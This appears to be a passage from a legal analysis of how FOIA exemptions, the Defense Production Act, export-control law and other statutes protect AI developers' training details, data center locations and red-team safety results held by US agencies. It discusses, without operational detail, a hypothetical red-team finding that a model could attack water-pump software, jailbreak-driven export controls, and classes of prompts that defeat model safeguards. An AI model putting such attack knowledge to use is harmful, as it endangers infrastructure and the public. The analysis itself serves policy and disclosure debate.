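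Exemption 4 can account for this kind of inference. In the Boeing 737 Max case, the trial judge let the Federal Aviation Administration withhold its own comments partly because readers could have used them to infer Boeing's information. But BIS would have to show how the calculation works. The Bureau of Prisons failed in *CREW* because it did not explain how each contract term would identify a supplier.

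The arithmetic also affects which facts BIS should withhold. If the number of chips is already public, the dates become the sensitive part, even if they look ordinary.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

Companies have kept training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, private and now partly disclose it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models have typically been too high. These errors are decent evidence that Anthropic had kept the real figures private.

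Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. An agency could no longer withhold that fact as confidential, but it could still withhold the exact figure for each model, because the upper limit does not reveal it. A 2022 California decision supports this distinction. In that case, a patent that described a technology in general terms did not settle whether a detailed user guide to it was confidential.

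A general statement can reveal more than it says outright. Within hours, readers on the forum LessWrong were discussing Kaplan's figure under a post by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. One pointed out that saying "most" models left open the possibility that the Mythos and Fable models had used more than 10^26 operations, and inferred that some of the Opus models had probably used less. Although these are only inferences, they narrow the range of values that Anthropic could say it is protecting.

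Other published figures are less specific to a single training run. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's computing and infrastructure bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. That total covers many activities, so it would not defeat a confidentiality claim about one model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives more detail, including a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute.

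Industry custom may also be changing. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss over time, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before later stages of training, and Kaplan noted that labs "rarely share this kind of data". Pachocki had proposed that labs commit not to cross common limits, based partly on loss, until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Labs that wanted outsiders to trust such a commitment would have to publish measurements, and they could no longer ask an agency to withhold the measurements they had published.

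That doesn't affect Larkspur's claim directly, because the test is how Larkspur treats its own information. Its lawyers should still compare the BIS report with the company's blog posts, technical papers and investor presentations before swearing that it keeps all these figures private.

### Cluster locations

A cluster of 100,000 chips is difficult to keep secret. The research group Epoch AI tracks the largest AI data centers using satellite images, building permits and company disclosures, and its *Overview* of the project offers the data as a free download. On November 18, 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which uses this data, showed 76 operating sites and 20 under construction.

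Satellite images can reveal these sites because their chips produce so much heat that the buildings need enormous chillers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that the group combines the images with permits and hardware specifications to estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". TechSpot reported that the evidence for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio included land-use maps and permits for natural gas turbines.

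Records of a data center can appear before it is finished. DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say* identifies 17 proposed campuses among the projects in federal land records. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* names Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user, though the site is still under construction.

#### The address

If Larkspur applied for its building permit and power connection under its own name, it has not kept the address private, because the permit file is public even if it is harder to search than a company's website. Exemption 4 should therefore not protect the address.

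However, developers often build through subsidiaries with unrelated names, so a site's address may be public while Larkspur's connection to it is not. Oil refineries are about as hard to hide as data centers, but in 2021 a judge in Washington let the Environmental Protection Agency withhold refineries' names and locations because disclosing them would have revealed which ones had applied for an exemption from fuel rules. Larkspur could similarly argue that its secret is which site it uses.

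That argument is weaker than it was in 2021. The judge relied on the refineries' "business interest" in the information, but the D.C. Circuit has since held in *CREW* that the information itself must be commercial. A rental agreement between Larkspur and a data center's owner would easily meet that requirement, but a bare address might not. In 2002 the same court refused to treat the locations of owl sightings as commercial information, although developers cared a great deal about them, because the government had created the data and nobody showed that those who supplied it had a commercial interest in it. Larkspur has a stronger case because it supplied the address itself and runs a business there.

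#### Capacity, layout and security

An outside analyst's published satellite-based estimate of the site's capacity does not by itself end Larkspur's claim to confidentiality for the exact figure, because the legal test concerns how the owner treats the information. But the estimate makes harm harder to prove. For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's site has the equivalent of about 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips, supported by 237 megawatts of power. If a comparable estimate existed for Larkspur's site, BIS would have to explain what a competitor could do with the exact figure that it could not do with the estimate.

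A good answer would be that the estimate could be wrong in ways that matter. Epoch AI labels Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site "speculative", and for most sites it calculates computing power from electrical capacity and the efficiency of typical chips. *Largest AI Data Center*, a repost of one of Epoch AI's notes, says that the operators of a few sites, such as Colossus 1 and 2, disclosed their chip types and counts directly. The operator of those two sites could hardly claim that the same counts are secret, but Larkspur could make that claim about its own because it has disclosed nothing.

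The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a model of data center activity that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells to companies. Customers evidently pay for better estimates even though anyone can see the facilities from above, which helps an agency argue that exact figures have value.

Whether computing capacity is "commercial" may depend on how its owner uses it. A cloud company sells its capacity, while Larkspur uses its cluster to make models. A court that follows the Ninth Circuit might therefore liken the number of Larkspur's chips to the number of Allied Universal's guards. Most judges would probably distinguish the two, but the question is unsettled.

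The network plan is easier to protect. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings with a common owner or operator as one data center and notes that they "may or may not be networked together". A satellite image cannot show whether the buildings are networked, which determines whether Larkspur can use all 100,000 chips for one run. The plan also describes equipment that Larkspur uses to make its product.

The guards' schedule would be the most dangerous page for a saboteur to have, but it is among the least commercial because it does not describe a sale, a product or how to make one. Larkspur could argue that an attack would ruin its business, but under *CREW* that argument is not enough by itself. BIS would want another exemption to withhold this page.

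### When Exemptions 1 and 7(F) could apply

Agencies could once withhold such records more easily. For about three decades, many courts let them use Exemption 2, which covers internal personnel rules and practices, to withhold material that might help someone break the law. The Supreme Court ended this in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a case about maps and data on explosives stored at a naval base in Washington State. The Court held that Exemption 2 covers only personnel matters and pointed the government to other exemptions, including 1 and 7.

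**Exemption 1** covers information that officials have properly classified in the interest of national defense or foreign policy. Executive Order 13526 (2009), the basic order on classification, sets four conditions. An official with classification authority must make the decision. The government must own, control or have produced the information. The information must concern a subject on the order's list, which includes technology related to national security, infrastructure vulnerabilities and weapons of mass destruction. The official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security.

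BIS could try to classify its copy of the network plan or the water-pump findings. A requester could dispute whether the government "controls" information that a private company developed and still holds. Classifying the agency's copy would not normally stop Larkspur from publishing its own, unless the company had agreed to secrecy or another law applied. But if officials met the conditions for classification, a judge would give considerable weight to their prediction that disclosure would cause damage. A properly classified record is therefore about as secure from FOIA as an agency can make it.

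The order also lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that meets the standard and that the individual items don't reveal. A BIS list of every large US cluster with its capacity, owner and current training run might qualify, even if Larkspur's address alone does not.

Commercial sensitivity alone does not justify classifying a record, and the order forbids classification to restrain competition or prevent embarrassment. An agency may classify a record after receiving a request for it, but a senior official must take part in or direct the decision and consider the documents one by one. The government has already invoked Exemption 1 for its AI testing records.

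**Exemption 7(F)** covers records compiled for law enforcement purposes if their release could reasonably be expected to endanger anyone's life or physical safety. The guards' schedule might meet the second condition, but the first is harder to meet. In the Federal Register notice, BIS said it needed the reports to judge whether the defense industry could use advanced models and whether the government should support their development, which is industrial planning rather than law enforcement.

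Courts read "law enforcement" fairly broadly when an agency is trying to prevent attacks. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit let a federal water agency withhold maps of the land that would flood if two dams on the Mexican border failed. A security agency that collected data center plans to protect the sites from sabotage would have a similar argument.

The Supreme Court held in *John Doe Agency v. John Doe Corp.* (1989) that an agency can "compile" records for law enforcement even if another agency first gathered them for a different reason. If the FBI obtained Larkspur's security plan while investigating a threat to the site, Exemption 7(F) could cover the plan in the FBI's file. The exemption would be much harder to apply to a quarterly report that had never left BIS's survey office.

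### Safety results

The water-pump finding is the hardest part of the report to classify. The closest precedents favor Larkspur, because the D.C. Circuit has treated safety data on medical devices and reports on problems at nuclear plants as commercial. Larkspur, too, tested a model it intends to sell, and the results will affect when it can release the model and with what restrictions.

Other decisions support the opposite conclusion. In 1998 a federal judge in Illinois held that records of medical emergencies on airline flights were not commercial just because they came from a commercial operation. The judge called the emergencies chance events that happened while planes were in the air. The comparison with Larkspur's finding is imperfect because that finding came from a deliberate test of its product, but an accident at the data center would be quite similar. In 2013 a judge in Washington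 rejected the idea that companies have a commercial interest in every record about their business, and held that embarrassment or damage to a company's reputation does not make information commercial.

A federal court in Washington, D.C., would probably accept that red-team results on a product nearing release are commercial information. The claim would be weaker for a research model that Larkspur never planned to sell. In the Ninth Circuit, the claim would be doubtful even for the product nearing release, because a test result is not for sale and does not describe an exchange.

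Protection could also depend on who ran the test. The D.C. Circuit held in 1974 that a noncommercial scientist's research design was not commercial information, even if the scientist's career depended on it. A court could reach the same conclusion about the methods of a university team that studied Larkspur's model independently. If Larkspur hired the team, BIS could rely on Larkspur's commercial interest instead.

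The testing method may qualify as a trade secret even if the result does not. In 1999 a California court accepted information about compliance testing of a heart catheter as a trade secret. Larkspur could make a similar claim for an unusual testing procedure if the procedure was closely enough tied to how the company develops its models. The result, 11 successes in 40 attempts, describes how the finished product performs, and courts have not treated facts like that as trade secrets.

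Larkspur might also argue that its report is "privileged" because it candidly assesses the company's own failings. A federal court in Washington accepted this "critical self-evaluative" privilege under Exemption 4 in 1987, but it has little support elsewhere. Larkspur would have a stronger case if it proved that the report is commercial and confidential.

#### What developers have already made public

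When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card that describes the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Once Larkspur releases this model and reports the test in its system card, it can no longer claim that the published result is private.

State laws increasingly require such disclosures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they deploy a new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. New York and Illinois have similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Larkspur has not deployed its model, so the California law would not yet require it to publish a summary of this test.

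Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish under these laws. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) examined four state bills, including the California and New York ones, before they were final. It noted that trade secrets can cover far more than algorithms, including the amount of compute used, knowledge of what does not work, and even the fact that a company has achieved a certain capability. A developer might have to redact an efficient new test entirely if a competitor could reconstruct it from its basic premise.

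The bills required companies to describe and justify their redactions, and those explanations could later help in a FOIA case. If Larkspur redacted the prompts in its California disclosures and explained why, BIS could use this as evidence that the company keeps them private. If Larkspur published the prompts there but marked them confidential for BIS, the journalist could easily argue that they aren't confidential.

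Even an unredacted public document can leave out most of the evidence behind it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Anthropic had not asked it to comment on specific redactions, but METR found that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. If an agency received that evidence, the published report would not defeat a confidentiality claim for the evidence.

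#### What BIS could separate and release

BIS could probably release part of the safety section and withhold the rest. It could tell the journalist that Larkspur tested the model for cyberattacks, how often the attack succeeded and that the company added safeguards. It could withhold the prompts and the details of the safeguards. It could also withhold the name of the software, at least until the software's maker fixes the flaw.

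An agency can also publish the results of biological tests without publishing the attack steps they cover. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps.

To withhold the name of the flawed software under Exemption 4, BIS would have to present the discovery of the flaw as Larkspur's confidential information, because the software's maker may not know about the flaw and so cannot have kept it private. Yet most of the damage from release would fall on the maker and the cities that use its pumps. Exemption 4 considers harm to business interests and does not separately cover danger to a water supply, so BIS might need to classify the name or rely on the DPA clause.

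#### The argument over public access

One argument for publishing safety results is that the people who bear the risk need them to prepare. A water company, for example, can't prepare for an attack it has never heard of. Researchers also need the results to check a developer's claim that its safeguards work, since the developer has a financial reason to interpret its own tests generously. Anthropic, itself a developer, has argued that "the public needs more information" as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. Publication would also let people judge how the government responded to a warning.

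The case against disclosure is strongest for the details of safety results. A working prompt saves an attacker the effort of finding one, and a description of a failed safeguard shows which weakness to exploit. An attacker can use this information without the factory or sales staff a competitor might need. A hostile government could use even a bare success rate to identify which model is worth stealing.

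These arguments mostly concern different sentences of the same report. The success rate is useful to a water company but gives an attacker little, particularly once the model is released and the attacker can try it directly. The prompts mostly help the attacker. Some of the danger also passes with time, because a flaw is of little use to an attacker once everyone has fixed it. That favors releasing headline results early and technical details late or never. Biological details are the main exception to delayed release, because the human body's vulnerabilities can't be fixed the way software flaws can.

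Judges cannot strike this balance under FOIA's Exemption 4. In 1999 the D.C. Circuit refused to weigh the public benefits of disclosing drug safety records against a company's commercial interests, reasoning that Congress had already done so. If Larkspur's finding is confidential commercial information and its release would harm the company's business, a court will not order BIS to release it just because cities need to know. Exemption 4 does not protect a finding that is dangerous but not commercial.

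Hattingh proposes a different rule for the state laws. A company could not redact a trade secret if the public needed it to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks, though it could still redact for public safety or national security. State officials could challenge doubtful redactions. FOIA already provides a version of this check, because a judge can read the disputed pages in private, but it has no similar limit on withholding trade secrets.

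Independent reviewers could tell the public whether a test supports a company's conclusion without publishing the prompts. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and to let them verify its safety practices and report incidents. The public would have to trust these reviewers, and a journalist could not use FOIA to check their work unless an agency also had the evidence.

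The table gives the likely results for Larkspur's report while the DPA is in force.

| | DPA clause | Exemption 4 | Trade Secrets Act | Exemptions 1 and 7(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training details | Bars officials from volunteering them; uncertain against a FOIA suit | Strong for methods; good for dates and amounts unless published | Bars unauthorized disclosure | Exemption 1 possible; 7(F) unlikely |
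| Cluster locations | Same | Weak for a public address; arguable for capacity; good for the network plan; weak for guard schedules | Same, but does not block a release FOIA requires | Exemption 1 possible for plans and combined lists; 7(F) only in law enforcement records |
| Safety results | Same | Arguable for unpublished findings; better for test methods; none for published results | Same, with the same limit | Exemption 1 possible for dangerous details; 7(F) only in law enforcement records |

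## Information given voluntarily or for an export licence

Larkspur's report got its broadest protection from section 705(d) of the DPA, because BIS demanded the report under section 705. Suppose that Larkspur instead lets government testers try its unreleased model, as Executive Order 14409 invites developers to do. If the testers found the same attack on water pumps, section 705(d) would not cover their findings, because the government would not have obtained them "under this section".

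An agency could try to extend the clause to information given voluntarily. Section 705(a) lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and "otherwise" is broad enough to include a request for voluntary disclosure. But officials would have to make that request under section 705, and Executive Order 14409 does not mention the DPA. The order also assigns most of the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, rather than to BIS, whose regulation makes survey answers confidential.

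Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act still apply to information submitted voluntarily. Any further protection depends on which agency receives it and on what terms.

### What Executive Order 14409 promises

The order of June 2, 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns "covered frontier models", meaning models that the NSA's director designates because of their advanced cyber capabilities. The director uses a classified test and consults other officials. Under section 3(b), officials had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer do three things:

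1. ask whether a model under development is covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
3. help choose the "trusted partners" that may use the model early.

The 30 days come before the developer's planned release to trusted partners, so the government may see the model well before the public does. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

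Under the order, the government's access must come with "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". The limits on "use" go beyond secrecy because they could stop an agency from studying a model for purposes the developer never agreed to. But the order does not define "appropriate", and the law firm Ropes & Gray advised developers to examine the detailed terms before joining.

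The promise also appears only in the second item of the list. The order sets no similar requirement for the technical documents a developer sends when it asks whether its model is covered, or for the customers it proposes as trusted partners. The framework may add one, but the order does not require it to.

Section 5(c) provides that the order creates no right enforceable against the United States or its officials, so a developer could not sue under the order if an agency ignored the confidentiality requirements. The clause would also weaken a takings claim, since an expressly unenforceable promise gives a developer less to rely on than the statutory guarantee in *Monsanto*.

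If government testers use the model on the developer's own servers, the agency may never hold a copy that someone could request under FOIA. But the agency's test results, e-mails and access logs would be agency records. The test results are especially open to disclosure, because Exemption 4 covers information obtained "from a person" and the 1969 hearing-aid decision excluded from it tests that an agency ran itself. Withholding them will probably require another exemption.

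### The unpublished framework

The White House said on August 3 that it had completed the framework by the order's deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, several large technology companies went to Washington to review the document (Forlini, 2026).

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from anonymous sources. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that it excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limits on employees' access. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and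 Authorities* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's FOIA suit, takes these to be the company's employees.

These would be useful precautions against theft. But officials from several parts of the administration would take part in each review, so more people would learn a developer's secrets than if one office did the work.

Even companies that have seen the framework may struggle to prove what it promises. The White House did not let people at the August meeting scan or photograph the final version, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), so they have had to rely largely on memory. A developer that later claimed the government had promised confidentiality would need a separate signed agreement or good notes. Companies that missed the meeting know less, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes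 an industry worry that they may stay out of the framework because of this.

In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, August 3, 2026), five Democratic senators asked which laws the administration relies on to restrict models. They also asked how it would protect confidential business information when a company contests a restriction, and how it would record changes it asks developers to make, consistent with FOIA and the Federal Records Act. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI framework. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked in October about the industry's influence on the framework.

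A White House official had already defended the secrecy in August, telling Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

That remark may cause the government trouble in court. Bot Mutiny reports that the government's October list of withheld records includes a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government withheld it partly under Exemption 1, which covers only properly classified records. Officials may have classified the document after the August remark, or it may describe the classified test for covered models. Either way, a judge would want to know who classified it, when and why.

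The government also cited Exemption 5, which protects privileged communications within the government. Its claim for a draft of the executive order looks fairly ordinary. The framework is harder to withhold as an internal deliberation, because it is a finished policy that officials showed to companies. The government might still argue that another privilege applies.

### Cooperative research agreements

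Many developers also give models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. The State of Brand reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, and that all five major US developers take part voluntarily.

The law on cooperative research and development agreements, 15 U.S.C. 3710a(c)(7), would protect this work best. In such an agreement, a federal laboratory and an outside party each contribute people, equipment or other resources to a research project, but the laboratory doesn't pay the outside party. The law has separate rules for information the outside party brings and information the project produces.

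Under subparagraph (A), the government may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the company through the project. The rule uses Exemption 4's definitions, so a safety result that is not "commercial" would still not be protected. But it requires the agency to withhold information that Exemption 4 only permits it to withhold. A later official could not decide to publish the company's training method, and the agency would not have to show foreseeable harm to withhold it.

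Under subparagraph (B), the laboratory's director may protect new information from the project for up to five years, including from disclosure under FOIA, if it would have been a trade secret or confidential commercial information had the company supplied it. This lets CAISI protect results that its own staff produce. The protection is optional, so a developer should get a commitment to it in writing before testing starts.

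Courts have accepted the statute under Exemption 3. The Department of Justice cites decisions from Maine in 1996 and Washington in 2002.

Whether section 3710a covers CAISI's work depends on the agreements. In 2024 the center's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, described its arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic as memoranda of understanding, but it used cooperative research agreements for a large consortium of companies and researchers. The statute defines cooperative research agreements by what the parties contribute, so a joint testing project could qualify whatever the document is called. But a requester could argue that a memorandum that only expresses an intention to work together does not qualify. A developer can avoid the dispute by having the agreement cite section 3710a.

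### The NSA's secrecy statute

The NSA has an unusually strong secrecy law, 50 U.S.C. 3605, under which no law requires the agency to disclose its organization, its functions or "any information with respect to the activities thereof". Those activities would include testing AI models to decide which ones are covered.

The statute can protect even the fact that a company has communicated with the NSA. After Chinese hackers attacked Google in 2010, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, asked the NSA for its communications with the company. The NSA refused to confirm or deny that it had any. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal under Exemption 3, because an answer could reveal something about how the NSA helps protect private companies' systems.

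A journalist who asked the NSA for its tests of Larkspur's model would probably get nothing, and might not learn whether the tests took place. The NSA would not have to show that the results are commercial, that they came from Larkspur or that their release would cause harm. The statute's wording is not limited to files in the NSA's own offices, so another agency could try to use it to withhold a document that describes the NSA's tests.

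The law gives a developer limited protection because it protects the NSA's secrets and only incidentally the company's. It lets the NSA withhold information but does not forbid the agency to disclose it. If the NSA decided to share its findings, Larkspur would have to rely on the Trade Secrets Act, a contract or classification rules. A document that mentions the NSA only in passing would also be hard to describe as information about the agency's activities.

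### Software flaws and the 2015 cyber law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to exchange information about cyber threats with the government and one another. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes it as creating channels for sharing and protecting participants from liability. When companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" under the act, agencies must withhold them from FOIA requesters "without discretion". The act cites FOIA's Exemption 3 by section number.

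The law is not on the Department of Justice's list of statutes that courts have accepted, but its wording closely follows Exemption 3's first test, so it should qualify. Determining what counts as a cyber threat indicator is harder.

The term covers information necessary to describe or identify, among other things, a security vulnerability or a method of exploiting one. If Larkspur reported the flaw in the water-pump software under the act, the report would easily qualify. The main obstacles under Exemption 4, that the flaw belonged to another company and that Larkspur had no commercial interest in keeping it secret, would not matter. The prompts that produced the attack would probably qualify too, and a description of the fix could be a defensive measure. The success rate of 11 in 40 is less certain to qualify, because nobody needs it to identify the flaw.

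Weaknesses in the AI model itself are another matter. The act defines a security vulnerability as something that could help defeat a "security control", and a security control as something that protects an information system or its data from unauthorized interference. That leads to different answers for different weaknesses:

- A prompt that makes a model reveal another user's files defeats such a control, so the act should cover it.
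- A prompt that gets a model to write attack code is arguable. The safeguard it defeats protects other people's computers, and the definition does not clearly require the control to protect the system it belongs to.
- A prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen does not fit, because the safeguard protects people, not computers.

Training plans and cluster capacities are not cyber threat indicators either, unless they describe a threat or weakness. According to Protect Democracy's memorandum, the act does not specifically address AI, and it is an open question in the renewal debate whether to extend the act to AI-assisted sharing.

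The government has nevertheless relied on this law to withhold its AI testing records, but its argument looks weak. A list of customers cleared to use a model does not ordinarily describe a threat, and the government wrote the framework itself rather than receiving it from a company. Parts of these documents may contain threat information, but that would justify withholding only those parts, not all 60 pages.

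The 2015 law fits better with GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the administration announced on July 14 under a different part of the order. Protect Democracy quotes a senior official saying that without the law, "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Ropes & Gray advised participants to check that the law protects the information they exchange.

Like the DPA, the law lapsed for six weeks in 2025, and it now expires on December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The House included a ten-year extension in its version of the annual defense bill. As of September 1, the Senate version had no matching provision, and Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, had said he would not let an extension advance without unrelated policy changes. A developer that reported a flaw during a lapse would have to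 rely mainly on Exemption 4.

### The June 2026 export controls

On June 12, ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, BIS directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models within 90 minutes, including access for its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

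According to the senators' letter from Senator Schiff's office, the administration cited an undisclosed national security concern, later described as a narrow "jailbreak" (a way to get a model past its safeguards). Anthropic and the Commerce Department negotiated in private. On June 26 Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of trusted partners, and on June 30 the department lifted the controls entirely.

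Also on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The company said that the government had requested the limited release and that it had told the government who the partners were. In July the administration cleared a broad launch.

Critics say these events show that the framework is voluntary in name only. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the controls on Anthropic implicitly threaten every developer, although it accepts that they may have been legitimate. The administration still calls the framework voluntary and can cite section 3(c) of the order, under which nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license or approval before release.

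Section 3(c) is only a partial answer, because it does not limit BIS's separate power over exports. But the controls on Anthropic came seven weeks before the framework was complete, so they cannot show that the administration punishes companies for staying out of it. OpenAI's statement is better evidence of pressure. A company that has just seen the government shut off a competitor's product has good reason to agree to a request, even if it could legally refuse.

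Confidentiality depends more on the legal power officials use to get the information than on how free the company felt to refuse. Since *Argus Leader*, compelled and voluntary submissions face the same test under Exemption 4. But a separate confidentiality statute also covers information that BIS gets through export controls, so a company that answers a BIS directive may have better protection than one that volunteers the same facts.

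### Export license files

Under 50 U.S.C. 4820(h), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the government must withhold information that it obtains in connection with license applications, reporting requirements, enforcement or "other operations" under the act. The protected material includes the application, the license and the government's decision. The act also cites Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act, as a statute passed after 2009 must do to qualify under that exemption. Courts have repeatedly accepted this protection or its predecessor. The most recent such decision on the Department of Justice's list is *Husch Blackwell LLP v. Department of Commerce*, decided in Washington in April 2026.

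For a developer facing a FOIA suit, this law offers stronger protection than the DPA clause because it cites Exemption 3 and is permanent. A training plan attached to a license application would therefore be better protected from disclosure to a requester than the same plan in a survey answer.

The export provision protects less against disclosure by the government itself. The Secretary of Commerce can release information after determining that this is in the "national interest", which could include economic or political aims with little connection to national defense. In *Kreps*, the D.C. Circuit rejected an older export clause partly because that standard left officials so much freedom. Current law avoids much of the problem by listing the kinds of information that officials must withhold.

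The provision probably covers whatever Anthropic sent BIS to get the June controls lifted, such as evidence about the jailbreak, details of its fixes or the names of customers seeking access. Coverage would not depend on Anthropic having filed a formal license application, because the phrase "other operations" is broad. The protection would also continue after BIS lifted the controls, because it depends on how the government obtained the information.

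This protection has two gaps. First, a copy that Anthropic gave a White House office under Executive Order 14409 would not become export information just because BIS held the same document. Second, BIS had never used this authority to control access to a model. If a court held that the June directive exceeded the act, a requester could argue that BIS had not obtained the company's answers under the act. A court would have good reason to avoid that result, as it would with a defective DPA survey.

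The export provision might have helped the government in the Protect Democracy case. The 28 trusted-partner records, dated June 25 to September 17, include one letter from the Commerce Department. If that letter authorized partners to use Mythos 5 while the controls were in force, section 4820(h) would be a more natural basis for withholding it than a law on sharing cyber threat information.

### Statute, contract or promise

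A signed confidentiality agreement gives less protection than a statute but considerably more than the order alone. It can serve as the assurance of confidentiality that some judges require under Exemption 4, and it can support a claim for damages if the government breaks it, but it cannot stop a release that FOIA requires. The official who signs must have actual authority to bind the government, so a letter from a White House adviser may not be enough.

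An agreement should also outlast a policy. A president could revoke Executive Order 14409 as easily as President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, but the revocation would not by itself cancel a contract an agency had already signed.

| Protection | Type | Effect on a FOIA request | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Statute | Strong; courts accept it | The Secretary may release information in the "national interest" |
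| NSA secrecy law | Statute | Strong for NSA activities | The NSA may choose to disclose |
| Cooperative research law | Statute that depends on an agreement | Strong for information that meets Exemption 4's tests | Existing test agreements may not qualify |
| 2015 cyber law | Temporary statute | Probably strong for software flaws | Narrow; expires December 11 |
| Signed confidentiality agreement | Contract | Helps under Exemption 4 | Usually only money after a breach |
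| Executive Order 14409 and its framework | Executive promise | May help under Exemption 4 | Unenforceable as an order; terms unpublished |

A developer that wants the government to test its model can combine several of these protections. Larkspur could have CAISI run the tests under a cooperative research agreement, which would protect the results for five years, and report the water-pump flaw separately under the 2015 law. If it also joined the White House framework, it could ask for a signed agreement that covers its technical documents and customer lists as well as access to the model.

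## Sharing with other agencies, contractors and Congress

Even if a court lets BIS withhold Larkspur's report from the journalist, the Defense Department might ask for the cluster plans, BIS might hire a contractor to analyze the red-team results, and a House committee might request the whole file. FOIA's exemptions do not settle whether BIS may share the information in any of these cases. That depends on what "disclose" means in the confidentiality statutes and on whom those statutes bind.

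### Other agencies

The DPA clause forbids anyone to publish or disclose survey answers, but it does not mention other agencies. By contrast, according to the notes in the U.S. Code, the repealed 1953 paragraph barred disclosure of the Office of Price Stabilization's files "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department.

An agency that wants Larkspur's report would argue that in 1953 Congress had no need to mention transfers between agencies if "published or disclosed" already covered them. On this view, the general clause restricts only release to the public, and Congress wrote a stricter rule for one set of files.

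Larkspur could argue the opposite from the same words. Congress treated giving another agency a file as one way to "disclose" it, which suggests that the word ordinarily includes such transfers. Congress also used narrower language elsewhere in the DPA. The rule on offset reports, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 701.5*, forbids BIS only to "publicly disclose" them.

The Justice Department has interpreted almost identical wording to allow sharing. Its *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* (1981) concerned the successor to the export clause in *Kreps*, which still protected older records from being "published or disclosed". The department's lawyers conceded that one could read this as a "blanket prohibition" on disclosure outside the Commerce Department. They concluded that Congress had meant to bar only disclosure to the public, because members had talked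 throughout the debates about keeping secrets from competitors. Those debates were about exports, so they are weaker evidence of what Congress meant in the DPA.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) interprets the DPA clause the same way. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the clause as a ban on "public disclosure". In its *Defense Industrial Base Assessment*, a survey form for a study with a Defense Department agency, BIS promised not to share individual answers with any "non-government entity". BIS explained in the Federal Register (2015) that the agency requesting a study also helps choose the companies. A company that answers such a survey therefore has little basis for claiming that it expected no other agency to see the results.

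The clause therefore probably allows transfers for official purposes, though no court appears to have decided the question. Larkspur's best authority against this reading is the Justice Department's *Disclosure of Confidential Business Records* (1980). The auto-safety regulator wanted to give General Motors' confidential records to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the department's lawyers concluded that it could not. The auto-safety law allowed disclosure to officials carrying out the same part of that law, so the lawyers inferred that Congress had excluded everyone else.

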